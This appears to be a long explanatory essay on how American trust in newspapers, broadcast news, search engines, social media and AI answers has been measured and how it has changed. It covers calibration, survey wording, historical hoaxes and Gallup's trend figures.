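# How public trust in newspapers, broadcasting, search engines, social media and AI answers has risen and fallen

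## What trust in an information source means and how it is measured

Most of what people know about public affairs comes from reporters, broadcasters and, lately, software, which select and arrange a few facts out of many. Few readers can check the result for themselves. Pollsters, historians and regulators have long asked whether the public believes these sources and whether it should. The best-known finding is a decline in the United States. Gallup found that 72% of Americans had high trust in the mass media in 1976 and just over half did around 2000, according to iMediaEthics, a site that covers journalism ethics. Figures like these have encouraged the view that each new medium wins the public's trust and then loses it. That may be true of only some media, and testing it requires knowing what a figure like 72% measures.

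### Information intermediaries and when they reached a mass public

An information intermediary is an organisation or system that selects, orders or rewrites information between its origin and the public. *Convergence, information intermediaries and media pluralism* (Helberger, Kleinen-von Königslöw and van der Noll, 2014) reserves the term for newer online gatekeepers such as search engines and social networks. *Digital Intermediaries*, from Germany's media regulators, die medienanstalten, uses it similarly, for services that draw attention to content by aggregating, selecting and presenting it. A commentary from APC, an association that campaigns on internet policy, also includes librarians, newspaper proprietors and broadcasters. This broader sense suits a comparison across a century and a half, because a newspaper editor and a ranking formula both affect what people see first.

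The five kinds of source differ in how much they alter the material they carry. Newspaper editors commission and choose stories and print them under the paper's name. Broadcasters do the same in sound and pictures, on a schedule. A search engine ranks pages that other people wrote and leaves the user to pick one. A social media feed orders posts from friends, strangers and news organisations in a single stream, so a careful report and a rumour can look alike.

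An AI answer is text that an AI system writes in reply to a question, either in a chatbot or as a summary above search results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) describes a shift from organising links to producing answers, and associates it with fewer visits to the sites that supplied the material. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that because these systems blend many sources into one reply, they compete with newspapers as well as search engines. Readers of a blended answer have to trust how the system combined its sources as well as the sources themselves, whereas a page of search results shows which site each result comes from.

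Researchers have used different measures to date the spread of these media. Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006), in *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, calculated daily newspaper circulation per head in large American cities. The figures for radio and television sets come from the US Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003). The Pew Research Center asked Americans whether they used search engines and, in *65% of online adults use social networking sites* (2011), whether they used social networks. For AI answers, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked the desktop browsing of a commercial panel of American households.

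| Medium | Early reach in the US | Later reach in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Daily newspapers | 0.19 copies per head in large cities, 1870 | 0.61 copies per head, 1920 |
| Radio | 39% of households, 1930 | 73%, 1940 |
| Television | 9% of households, 1950 | 87%, 1960 |
| Search engines | 52% of Americans, January 2002 | 73%, February 2012 |
| Social networking sites | 5% of adults, February 2005 | 50%, May 2011 |
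| ChatGPT | 4.6% of active desktop households, October 2024 | about 7.9% at the peak, by July 2025 |

Because copies, sets, reported use and site visits are different measures, the table dates the arrival of each medium but does not rank them. The last row understates current use because it leaves out phones and stops in mid-2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, gave paying subscribers web search in October 2024 and opened that feature to people without accounts in February 2025. Shi and colleagues note that in November 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at one-fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search. By then, the European Commission had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

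### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a source is accurate and fair, and researchers usually measure it by asking people in surveys. Trustworthiness is how accurate and fair the source actually is. Reliance is acting on what a source says without checking it, whether or not the person reports trusting it. The three can easily differ. For example, a woman may tell a pollster that she thinks little of her local paper but still plan her evening around its cinema listings, which may be accurate.

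Most philosophers treat trust as a kind of reliance with something added, including exposure to betrayal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For measurement, it helps to separate trust and reliance more clearly. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use autopilots, navigation systems and other machinery, classes trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. It uses a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Survey answers about accuracy are closer to beliefs than to attitudes, but this matters less than the difference between what people think and what they do. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, since an operator may trust a machine and still not use it because they lack time or because switching it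 on is more trouble than it is worth.

They were concerned with appropriate reliance, which fails when people rely on a machine too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and put the benefits of automation at risk. A general campaign to raise trust in machines might have helped the mills but not the ship, whose crew already relied too much on automation.

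### Calibration

Lee and See use the word calibration for the match between trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. A simple version for information sources is a subtraction:

*calibration gap = the accuracy people believe a source has − the accuracy it has when checked*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users believe 90% of a chatbot's health answers are right, but doctors who check a sample find that 70% are. The gap between trust and accuracy is +20 points, which is over-trust, and users will act on errors they do not suspect. If, instead, readers believe 60% of the factual statements in a newspaper and checkers confirm 85%, the gap is −25 points. This is under-trust, and readers will reject accurate information.

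An average gap of zero can hide cases where people trust a source too much or too little. If a source gets 95% of sports results right and 55% of questions on tax law, a reader who expects 75% accuracy on everything is right on average, provided she asks about both equally often. But she under-trusts it by 20 points on sport and over-trusts it by 20 on tax. Lee and See treat this as a separate fault, a lack of specificity. Averaging over people can hide similar errors. If half the public thinks a source is always right, half thinks it is right 60% of the time, and checkers find that it is right 80% of the time, the average gap is zero although nobody has judged the source correctly. A large difference in trust between supporters of rival parties, called a partisan gap, can produce this pattern.

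Calculating the calibration gap also requires people's estimates of how much of a source's information is accurate, which pollsters rarely collect. Pew Research Center's *Search Engine Use 2012* (2012) found that 28% of search users said all or almost all of the information in their results was accurate or trustworthy, and another 45% said most of it was. The combined 73% is a share of people, not of results, so subtracting a measured accuracy rate from it would be meaningless. Pew also found that 66% agreed that search engines were a fair and unbiased source. Fairness is part of trust, but it can't be counted the way factual errors can, so the calibration gap covers only accuracy.

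### O'Neill's case for well-placed trust

In the BBC's Reith Lectures of 2002, the philosopher Onora O'Neill challenged the assumption, usual in public discussion, that low trust is the problem and more trust is the cure. Nobody can fully guarantee good conduct, she argued, because auditors check accounts and examiners check candidates, but someone then has to trust the auditors and examiners. People need trust only where they lack proof, so they will sometimes misplace it. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) therefore argues that people should aim to place trust with good judgement, which includes refusing it. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she gave the savers who handed their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff as an example of people with too much trust, and said that "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper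 aim." She remarked in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a Gresham College lecture, that badly placed trust is valuable chiefly to swindlers.

She argued that people need more than information to place trust well. They must be able to trace a particular claim to a particular source and check that source in some way. Agreement among several outlets is not a check, because outlets copy one another, and buying extra copies of a newspaper adds nothing to its credibility. She criticized the British press of the day on this point, since no rule required newspapers to make their evidence accessible to readers.

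O'Neill also doubted that the polls showed a loss of trust at all. Britons told pollsters that they distrusted many professions and institutions, but they went on drinking the tap water and queuing for operations. People who seriously distrust tap water boil it or buy bottled water. She concluded that the country had a "culture of suspicion", with little sign that people had stopped trusting in practice. She conceded that conduct proves little where people have no alternative. News is a middle case, because anyone can cancel a newspaper, but people also keep using a source out of habit, or because it is free and already on the screen. What she calls active trust is close to reliance, so her claim is roughly that reliance held up while professed trust fell. That can be true even if the polls were right.

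### How the wording of a question changes the answer

The General Social Survey, a long-running academic survey of Americans, asks how much confidence respondents have in the people running several institutions, including "the press". They can choose "a great deal of confidence, only some confidence, or hardly any confidence at all". When researchers wrote the question in the 1970s, most people took "the press" to mean a few newspapers and networks. Respondents now might think of a cable talk show or a website they loathe.

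Daniller, Allen and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Trust in the Press in a Changing Media Environment*, tested how the wording of survey questions affects measured trust. They randomly assigned each person in a representative sample of American adults to one of four versions of the same five questions. One version asked about "the news media" and another about the evening news programmes of ABC, NBC and CBS. The other two asked about up to three sources that respondents had named, either those they used most themselves or those they thought other Americans used most. Trust was lowest for "the news media" and highest for people's own sources, which 79% trusted always or most of the time. Of the sources people listed as their own, 72% had no party leaning.

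On a scale from 0 to 1, the named network programmes scored 0.14 higher than the unnamed media, while average confidence in the General Social Survey fell by 0.23 between 1973 and 2014. The researchers calculated that if people in 1973 had mainstream news in mind, and people in 2014 had whatever came to mind first, this change could account for over 60% of the decline (0.14 divided by 0.23). The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and an experiment at one date cannot show what respondents were thinking four decades earlier. The unnamed version also said "the news media" where the General Social Survey says "the press", a difference that could itself change what respondents picture. Even if the estimate is right, more than a third of the decline remains unexplained.

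Question wording also affects the partisan gap. In March 2017 the American Press Institute and the Associated Press-NORC Center asked one group about "the news media" and another about the news media they used most. Fortune (2017) reported that 17% called the news media "very accurate", while 34% said this of their own sources. Among Republicans, the figures were 8% for the news media and 40% for their own sources. Democrats gave the news media 31% and were close to Republicans in rating their own sources, so the 23-point gap between the parties nearly disappeared. The two groups were partly judging different things, since 41% of Republicans thought of broadcast television as the news media in general and 23% thought of it as something they often used.

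Polling firms differ in this way. Gallup asks about trust and confidence in "the mass media", with newspapers, television and radio as examples. Pew has asked about information from national news organisations, and in the poll that iMediaEthics compared with Gallup's, 77% had "a lot" or "some" trust in it. Part of the gap between the two polls comes from the answer choices. Pew counts "some" towards its total, whereas the General Social Survey offers "only some" as the middle choice.

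| Wording | What the respondent has to judge | What tilts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Confidence in the press" | The people running news organisations that the question leaves unnamed | Bad examples come to mind first |
| "Mass media" | Newspapers, television and radio in one lump | One answer has to cover outlets the respondent may rate very differently |
| "The news I use" | Sources the respondent has already chosen | People tend to drop sources they distrust |
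| "Information from social media sites" | Posts by friends, strangers and news organisations | The answer may concern the posters or the platform that ranks them |

A trend line that joins figures from these four questions reflects the change of question as well as any change in trust. Comparisons are safer within a single survey, where the same people answer the same question about two sources, or within a survey series that puts one question to comparable samples at intervals. Even in a series, Daniller and colleagues argue, the same words can take on a new meaning as the media change.

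### What each kind of evidence can show

Historical records show how far a medium reached and how its owners behaved, but they are weak evidence of whether people believed it. American daily newspapers sold 63.1 million copies a day in both 1973 and 1984, and those totals don't show what buyers thought of the contents. Surveys measure how much trust people say they have, though the answers depend on how the questions are worded. When a scandal falls between two rounds of a survey series, the results can show whether trust dropped afterwards, though other events in the same interval may also have affected it. Statistical studies can link distrust to party, age or choice of outlet, but people also leave sources they distrust, so distrust can be a cause of outlet choice as well as an effect. Experiments with random assignment deal with that problem, but they take place in an artificial setting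 and on a single date.

Browsing records come closest to measuring reliance, because they capture what people did. Shi and colleagues found that a visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. This shows that ChatGPT's users seldom check its answers by following links, but not how often they needed to or whether they take the answers on faith. The researchers could not see the prompts, and some requests, such as one for a birthday poem, need no checking. The two rates are also hard to compare, because some ChatGPT sessions involve no web search and a session is a larger unit than a query.

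Accuracy checks are the only direct measure of trustworthiness. Researchers compare a sample of a source's output with the facts and count the errors. The results apply only to the questions sampled and the date of the check. Measuring a calibration gap requires an accuracy check and a survey that cover the same source, subject and period. A poll on "the media", for example, cannot be paired with an error count from three newspapers.

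## Newspapers and early radio before regular polling

National polls of representative samples began only in the mid-1930s, so historians have to judge Americans' earlier trust in newspapers from sales figures, hoaxes, critics' complaints, professional codes and a few diaries and letters. Sales figures are the most plentiful of these, but people might buy a paper for the shipping prices, murder trials or jokes and believe very little of it.

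### Party papers and penny papers

Early American newspapers mostly did not claim to be impartial. As the quarrel with Britain grew after 1765, printers who had professed neutrality took sides, and most papers remained openly partisan until the end of the nineteenth century, according to the sociologist Michael Schudson's *The objectivity norm in American journalism* (2001). When a few papers in Philadelphia, New York and Boston tried to print both sides of the debate over ratifying the Constitution in 1787–88, supporters of ratification cancelled their subscriptions until the papers gave up. This is an unusual case in which a fall in sales shows what readers thought of the contents, because they were objecting to even-handed coverage.

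In the 1890s a typical Republican paper still described its own party's rallies as "monster meetings" and often left out the Democrats' rallies. Democratic papers did the reverse. Before polling, people used the size of rallies to predict the vote, so supporters of the two parties could expect opposite results. Jack Fuller, in *News Values*, suggests that most readers probably chose a paper for its slant and knew what they would find in it. If so, a party paper's circulation reflected how many people shared its politics more than how many believed its reporting.

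In the early 1830s New York's dailies cost six cents, usually sold fewer than 2,000 copies and depended on subscriptions or party money. Benjamin Day launched the New York Sun in 1833 as a penny paper, filled it with crime and gossip, and sent boys to shout its headlines in the street. High circulation and advertising paid for it. Editors of the six-cent papers felt obliged to vouch for the advertisements they printed, while penny editors accepted advertisements from anyone and left readers to judge claims such as an "infallible" cure for piles.

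### The Moon Hoax of 1835

Between 25 and 31 August 1835 the Sun ran six instalments, about 17,000 words, on discoveries that the astronomer Sir John Herschel had supposedly made through a giant telescope in South Africa. They included beavers that walked upright and used fire, and furry humans with bats' wings. Herschel knew nothing about the series. The Sun's editor, Richard Adams Locke, later admitted writing it.

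Many histories credit the story with a leap in the Sun's sales, from 8,000 copies to 19,360 in one version. The Museum of Hoaxes' *The Great Moon Hoax*, a detailed online history, traces the claim to a boast the paper printed on 28 August. Fifteen days earlier the Sun had claimed 26,000, probably because a fire had put its rival, the Herald, out of action. According to American Heritage, it had already claimed 15,000 a day by the middle of the year. O'Brien's *The story of the Sun, New York, 1833-1918* reproduces a breakdown of the 19,360 copies that also counts against a sudden surge. Regular subscribers in New York and Brooklyn took 16,140 of them, and only 2,000 were sold in the street, where a rush of curious new readers should have shown up. All these figures come from a publisher advertising his own success. Rival papers also reprinted the series, so people could read it without buying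 the Sun. Day made his money on a pamphlet of the full text, which by one later account sold 60,000 copies in under a month.

It is harder to establish how many people believed the story. Asa Greene, a New York editor, wrote in 1837 that "the credulity was general", and Edgar Allan Poe recalled that not one person in ten had doubted it. Yet Greene's own paper had answered the series at the time with a parody about lice on the moon. The Museum of Hoaxes reviewed the responses of fourteen papers and classed seven as sceptical and four as believing the story, but could not classify the other three. Editors knew the trade and may have been harder to fool than their readers, but at least one ordinary reader saw through the story too. Michael Floy, a young New Yorker, wrote in his diary that nobody could build a lens half the size that such observations would need.

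Checking was difficult for everyone else. Herschel really was in South Africa, and letters took weeks to cross the Atlantic. The Sun said it had copied the text from the Edinburgh Journal of Science but never produced the issue, and James Gordon Bennett of the Herald pointed out that the journal no longer existed. Hardly anyone but Bennett was angry. The historian Mario Castagnaro argues that this was because readers in the 1830s had no fixed expectation that news would be true and did not buy papers chiefly for their credibility. But Locke himself was trusted less afterward. When he tried a second hoax in another paper in 1838, a supposed lost diary of the explorer Mungo Park, no other newspaper mentioned it, and Poe remarked that Locke's columns had become "a suspected district".

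### The sensational press and the war with Spain

Sixty years later, William Randolph Hearst's New York Journal and Joseph Pulitzer's New York World were competing for a far larger public with huge headlines, crusades and scandal, a style critics called yellow journalism. In the older account of the Spanish-American War of 1898, the two papers were partly responsible for it. According to Columbia Journalism Review, both blamed Spain for the explosion that sank the American battleship Maine off Havana, often on exaggerated or invented evidence, although Pulitzer privately doubted that Spain had done it. In a famous anecdote that supports the older account, retold by National Geographic (2019), the artist Frederic Remington cabled Hearst from Cuba that there would be no war, and Hearst replied, "You furnish the pictures, and I'll furnish the war."

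W. Joseph Campbell, a professor of communications at American University, doubts that Hearst ever sent Remington a message promising to supply a war. Cubans were already fighting Spanish rule, which was why Hearst had sent Remington there, so the promise would have been absurd. Campbell argues that the United States went to war chiefly because of a humanitarian crisis. Spain tried to cut the rebels off from civilian support through a policy called reconcentration, and civilians suffered terribly from hunger and disease. He also says there is no evidence that President McKinley's administration looked to the yellow press for guidance on foreign policy (quoted in Seton Hill University, 2019).

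This is a strong reply to the idea that Hearst steered the White House. It is weaker against the possibility that coverage swayed voters, who then pressed Congress, which declared the war. Most Americans could learn of the suffering in Cuba only through newspapers, so Campbell's explanation depends on readers having believed at least the outline of what they read. Nobody recorded how many did, or whether the Journal's readers believed its coverage of the Maine. It is also hard to judge whether such a belief would have been correct, since historians told PolitiFact that the cause of the sinking is still in dispute.

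### Critics, codes and the claim to objectivity

Complaints about the press multiplied in the following decades, many of them from inside the trade. *The Problems of Journalism* (Rodgers, 2017) is an annotated bibliography of press criticism from a single trade journal, Editor & Publisher, covering 1901 to 1923. The best-known attack from outside the trade was *The Brass Check* (1919), by the socialist novelist Upton Sinclair. The title refers to the token that a customer bought in a brothel, and Sinclair charged that journalists sold themselves in much the same way to owners and advertisers. He drew heavily on his own quarrels with newspapers and the Associated Press. The book found many readers, which shows that there was an audience for distrust of the press, but those readers were not a representative sample of the public. In 1920 Walter Lippmann and Charles Merz took a more systematic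 approach and checked the New York Times's coverage of the Russian Revolution.

Journalists responded by trying to make journalism a profession. Pulitzer endowed a school at Columbia University in 1904 to "raise journalism to the rank of a learned profession". The American Society of Newspaper Editors adopted a code, the Canons of Journalism, at its first convention in 1923. The code, reproduced in Yarmouth Schools' *Student Publications*, makes good faith with the reader "the foundation of all journalism worthy of the name". Another canon required news reports to be "free from opinion or bias of any kind". The editors conceded in the code that they had no authority to enforce it.

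Scholars disagree about why impartiality became a moral rule at this point. A common explanation is that publishers dropped party loyalty to win readers from both sides. Schudson objects that daily readership rose from 3.5 million in 1880 to 33 million in 1920, so many styles of paper made money, and strongly partisan ones probably made the most. Others credit the telegraph, which rewarded short factual reports. Donald Shaw found that bias in Wisconsin papers' election coverage fell sharply between 1880 and 1884, as the share of stories from the wire services rose from 47% to 89%. Schudson replies that bias had not fallen at all when the share climbed from zero to 47%. The 1884 election was also unusual because several prominent Republican papers deserted their party's candidate.

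Schudson himself argues that journalists, having broken away from the political parties, adopted objectivity because they did not want the public to take them for publicists. Wartime propaganda had created a large publicity industry, and by 1920 one critic counted nearly a thousand "bureaus of propaganda" in Washington. Journalists passed around figures suggesting that press agents had inspired half or more of the stories in the New York Times. Objectivity also let reporters claim some of the prestige of science, and it gave editors a rule for controlling junior reporters.

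Readers who knew that a paper was Republican could discount its account of a Democratic speech. Editors who promised impartiality were asking readers to stop doing this, which was reasonable only if the promise was true. Joseph Cannon, a former Speaker of the House, thought in 1927 that the public had lost by the change. Under the old system, he argued, one party's papers reported the government's achievements and the other's exposed its failures, whereas independent papers preferred to describe a congressman's whiskers. There is no survey from before or after 1923 to show whether readers believed newspapers more once editors had promised to be impartial.

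### Newspapers against radio

Radio delivered news faster than newspapers and took advertising from them during the Depression. In 1933, under pressure from publishers, the news agencies stopped supplying the networks, and CBS began to gather its own news. That December, at the Biltmore Hotel in New York, the two sides agreed that the networks would stop gathering news. They would instead broadcast two five-minute bulletins a day from a Press-Radio Bureau, without sponsors and at hours that protected newspaper sales. Independent stations ignored the agreement and bought news elsewhere, and by 1935 two of the big agencies were selling to broadcasters again.

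The quarrel between newspaper publishers and broadcasters was mainly about money, but publishers also presented it as a question of whether radio was fit to carry news. This argument carried more weight because, since the Radio Act of 1927, broadcasters had held their licences on condition that they served the public interest. The most famous illustration of the publishers' point came on 30 October 1938, when Orson Welles's company performed *The War of the Worlds* on CBS. The programme was announced as a play, then imitated an evening of dance music interrupted by bulletins, first about explosions on Mars and then about an invasion of New Jersey. The next day's New York Times headline, quoted in Humanities' *The Fake News of Orson Welles* (2018), was "Radio Listeners in Panic, Taking War Drama as Fact".

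The Princeton psychologist Hadley Cantril gave the panic academic standing. The publisher's summary of his book *The Invasion from Mars* (Cantril, 1940) says that a million or more people were frightened and that several thousand ran into the streets, drove away or called the police. According to Campbell, in Big Think's *Halloween’s Media Myth*, Cantril estimated that at least 6 million people listened and that at least 1.2 million of them were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited". That is a fifth of the audience, and it includes people who were only excited, which is a normal response to a thriller. Time's review of the book, *Radio*, instead described the same 1.2 million as people who "ran for the exits", looked out for Martians or otherwise behaved oddly.

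Jefferson Pooley and Michael Socolow argue in Slate (2013) that hardly anyone panicked over the 1938 War of the Worlds broadcast. A ratings firm telephoned 5,000 households that night, and only 2% named the play or anything like it. None said they were listening to a news broadcast. Cantril relied instead on a poll taken six weeks later, after the newspapers had made the programme notorious, and he admitted that its audience estimate was more than twice as large as any other. He defended the poll because it reached small towns and homes without telephones. That is a fair reason to think the ratings were too low, but it does not account for people who later remembered hearing a broadcast they had only read about. Cantril's own researchers asked six New York hospitals, and none had a record of a case caused by the broadcast.

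A. Brad Schwartz read 1,400 letters written in response to the programme and, according to The Daily Beast, accused Cantril of deliberately oversampling frightened listeners. Letter writers are also unlikely to be typical listeners. Schwartz still takes a middle position, telling Michigan Public (2015) that "the hysteria existed but it was smaller than people tend to think". Pooley and Socolow (2018), in *When Historians Traffic in Fake News*, draw on research by Schwartz and others to estimate that the broadcast drove fewer than 50 Americans out of doors.

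They blame the newspapers for the legend, and there is contemporary evidence that the press was hostile to radio. Editor & Publisher warned that radio had yet to prove "that it is competent to perform the news job". Schwartz doubts that rivalry drove the coverage, and the timing partly supports him. The agencies had been selling news to stations for three years by then, and most papers dropped the story from their front pages within a day or two, which looks more like hasty reporting of wire-service anecdotes than a campaign. Far more people came to believe the newspapers' account of a national panic than had believed the invasion was real, and textbooks repeated that account for decades. The networks informally agreed with the federal regulator not to use fictional news flashes again.

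### Whether trust in newspapers ever peaked

Big-city newspaper circulation per head tripled between 1870 and 1920, a period that included the rally reports, Hearst's war coverage and *The Brass Check*. Newspapers reached more people while complaints about them grew louder. The circulation figures can't show whether readers believed their papers and ignored the critics, or shared the critics' doubts and enjoyed the papers anyway.

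This evidence is not enough to date a peak in trust. It does not show what share of readers believed their paper in 1835, 1898 or 1923, how belief differed between buyers and people who never bought a paper, or whether radio's first listeners trusted bulletins more than print. Newspapers may have begun by winning the public's trust, but for the years before polling that is a guess. By the time of Gallup's 1976 poll, newspapers had been a mass medium for well over a century.

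## Surveys of trust in newspapers and broadcast news since 1939

In 1938 the publisher Time Inc. set out to survey Americans about their press, using the polling operation of its magazine Fortune. When Fortune printed the results in August 1939, its sister magazine Time presented them as the first comprehensive facts in the long argument over press freedom. The survey found that 36.2% of people got most of their news from somewhere other than newspapers, but this figure doesn't show whether people believed what they read or heard.

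A few weeks later, with Europe at war, Gallup asked Americans how much confidence they had in the news from each side. Only 8% were completely confident in news from England and France, and 1% in news from Germany. Most of the rest had "some confidence". George Gallup's article on the poll shows that he knew both sides were putting out propaganda, so the answers look like sensible caution rather than hostility to newspapers or radio. The question was about where the news came from, not which medium carried it, so the results are not comparable with later polls on the media.

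### Roper's question about conflicting reports

The best-known early question that pollsters went on repeating dates from 1959. Elmo Roper, who had conducted Fortune's polls, asked a national sample which they would be most and least inclined to believe if they got "conflicting or different reports of the same news story" from radio, television, magazines and newspapers. That December he gave the answers to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, and the trade magazine Broadcasting (1959) printed them.

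| Medium | Most believable | Least believable |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers | 32% | 24% |
| Television | 30% | 9% |
| Radio | 12% | 11% |
| Magazines | 10% | 23% |
| No opinion | 16% | 33% |

The Television Information Office, a new body that promoted the television industry, commissioned this survey. Roper conducted the interviews shortly after the public learned that producers had rigged quiz shows, yet almost as many respondents believed television as believed newspapers, and far fewer disbelieved it. When asked which single medium they would keep, 42% chose television and 32% chose newspapers.

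Television overtook newspapers on the belief question in Roper's next survey, in 1961, by 39% to 24%. It stayed ahead in 1963, 1964 and 1967, and by the early 1980s about half of respondents chose it.

Newspaper people and some academics were suspicious of the wording of Roper's question. Richard Carter and Bradley Greenberg thought that asking about conflicting reports would favor television, because viewers would prefer what they had seen. To test this, they interviewed just over 500 adults by telephone around San Jose, California, for *Newspapers or Television* (1965). They dropped magazines from Roper's list. Half the sample answered his question right away. The other half first said what percentage of the news they believed on radio, on television and in newspapers, taking each in turn.

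The result went against their suspicion. People who answered Roper's question without rating the media beforehand chose television over newspapers by 46% to 29%. Among people who had first rated each medium separately, the lead grew to 53% to 22%. The separate ratings were even worse for newspapers. On average, people believed 82% of the news on television, 77% on radio and 68% in newspapers. Of those who rated both newspapers and television, 62% rated television higher and 14% rated newspapers higher. Even among people who got most of their news from newspapers, twice as many rated television above newspapers as the reverse.

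So Roper's wording had slightly favored newspapers, at least in San Jose. Carter and Greenberg suggested this was because people thought newspapers were both right and wrong more often than television. Respondents who chose newspapers praised their accuracy and completeness. Those who chose television rarely mentioned either quality. They complained that newspapers exaggerated or took sides, and 29% said they would believe television because they could see the event happen. That is a weak reason, since an editor chooses the pictures as well as the words. Carter and Greenberg also noted that some people simply liked watching a commentator read what might be the same wire-service copy.

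The San Jose ratings are close to the estimates of believed accuracy needed to measure a calibration gap. But without an accuracy check of the same local news, television's 14-point lead over newspapers shows only a difference in what people believed.

Roper's question is more limited as a record of trust over time because respondents had to choose between media, so their answers show only how media ranked against one another. If every respondent had lost half their trust in both newspapers and television between 1961 and 1981, each could still have given the same answer. Measuring whether trust itself fell requires a question about trust in the news media that doesn't involve comparing one medium with another.

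### Confidence in the press and trust in the mass media

In 1973 the General Social Survey, which had started a year earlier, first asked its question about the people running the press, interviewing about 1,500 adults at home. Gallup has asked since 1972 how far people trust the mass media to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. People can answer a great deal, a fair amount, not very much or none at all, and the headline figure combines the first two.

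On that measure, between 68% and 72% of Americans trusted the media in the 1970s, according to Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.* (2025). The next reading, in 1997, was 53%. Trust stayed just above half until 2004, when it dropped to 44%, and has not reached a majority since. Gallup's *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low* gives 32% for 2016, during the contest between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Trust recovered to 45% in 2018, then fell to 40% in 2020, 31% in 2024 and 28% in 2025. The September 2026 reading was 33%.

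Gallup also asks a separate question each summer about confidence in a list of institutions, including newspapers and television news. Respondents say whether they have a great deal, quite a lot, some or very little confidence in each, and the headline figure again adds the top two answers. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), which gives the full results from telephone interviews with 1,001 adults, reports 17% for newspapers and 14% for television news. Of the 17 institutions on the list, only Congress scored lower than television news.

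| Year | Trust in the mass media | Confidence in newspapers | Confidence in television news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 55% | 33% | 34% |
| 2004 | 44% | 30% | 30% |
| 2016 | 32% | 20% | 21% |
| 2018 | 45% | 23% | 20% |
| 2025 | 28% | 17% | 11% |
| 2026 | 33% | 17% | 14% |

The figures fall in all three columns, but their levels differ, mostly because of the answer choices. The first column includes people with "a fair amount" of trust, whereas the other two exclude people with "some" confidence. If "some" were included, the 2026 figures would be 52% for newspapers and 44% for television news.

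The columns also differ on the recovery after 2016. Trust in the mass media rose 13 points in two years, while confidence in newspapers rose three and confidence in television news fell by one. Timing may explain part of the difference. In 2016 Gallup measured trust in the mass media in September, late in an unusually bitter campaign, and confidence in newspapers and television news in June. The 32% may reflect a mood that lasted only a few weeks, in which case the later rise was partly a return to normal.

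Television has also lost the lead it had in Roper's surveys. Confidence in television news has been lower than confidence in newspapers every year since 2017. The gap is small, three to six points, but each year's respondents rated both, and ten years of gaps in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. The comparison with the 1960s is looser, because what people picture as "television news" has changed since then.

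### The missing years between 1976 and 1997

Gallup recorded trust at 72% in 1976 and 53% in 1997 but did not ask the question in between, so the series does not show when trust fell. Charts usually join the two figures with a straight line, which implies a steady loss of about a point a year, but trust could also have fallen sharply in 1981 and then stayed flat, or held up until 1995.

In the General Social Survey, which continued through Gallup's gap, the share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in the people running the press rose from 23% in 1973 to 28% in 1976. It then fell to about 18% by the later 1980s and about 11% in 1993. By 2014 it had fallen only about three more points. Nearly all of the fall in strong confidence therefore took place during that gap, apparently in two stages, around 1980 and around 1990.

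Gallup's question about confidence in institutions, asked over the same years, gives some support. Confidence in newspapers fell from a high of 51% in 1979 to 33% by 1998. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (2026) shows that average confidence across a set of institutions dropped sharply in the early 1980s and again in the early 1990s, partly recovering each time. Newspapers apparently lost public confidence at the same time as banks, Congress and other institutions.

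One weakness of this evidence is that the General Social Survey asks about the people who run the press, which is not quite the same as asking whether the reports are accurate. A fall in the top answer could also mean that people moved only one step, to "only some" confidence, but Daniller and colleagues found that the average over all three answers fell as well. They object that "the press" changed its meaning. This is less of a problem before 1993, when few Americans would have thought of websites, though cable channels and talk radio were already growing.

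If the dating is right, most of the American decline came before the web had a mass public, so search engines and social media cannot have started it. Both the General Social Survey and Gallup's newspaper question show confidence rising during the 1970s, so 1976, where these charts usually start, is close to a peak and a doubtful baseline for normal trust. How far trust had risen to reach that peak is unknown, since neither series goes back before 1972.

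### Whether the rise in 2026 is real

Saad (2026), in *U.S. Media Trust*, reported for Gallup that trust had risen from a record low of 28% in September 2025 to 33% in September 2026. Whether this was a real change depends on sampling error, the difference between a sample's answers and those the whole population would have given.

The 2025 poll covered 1,000 adults and had a margin of error of plus or minus 4 points, according to Mediaite's *Trust in Media Sinks to All-Time Low* (2025). This means that if Gallup ran the same poll many times over, about 95% of the readings would land within 4 points of the true figure. Suppose the 2026 poll had the same margin, as Gallup's June survey did. Either reading could be off in either direction, so the uncertainty about the change is larger than the uncertainty about each reading. But the two errors are independent and will often partly cancel, so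 the margins do not simply add up to 8. They combine as the sides of a right-angled triangle do:

*margin on the change = √(4² + 4²) = √32 ≈ 5.7 points*

The measured rise is 5 points, but the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 10.7, so based on these two readings alone, the rise could be noise.

Gallup's 4-point margin, though, is for answers near 50%, where sampling error is greatest. For readings of 28% and 33%, the margins are about 3.6 and 3.8 points, which combine to 5.2. The 5-point rise still falls just short of that, but the published percentages are rounded, so it is a close call.

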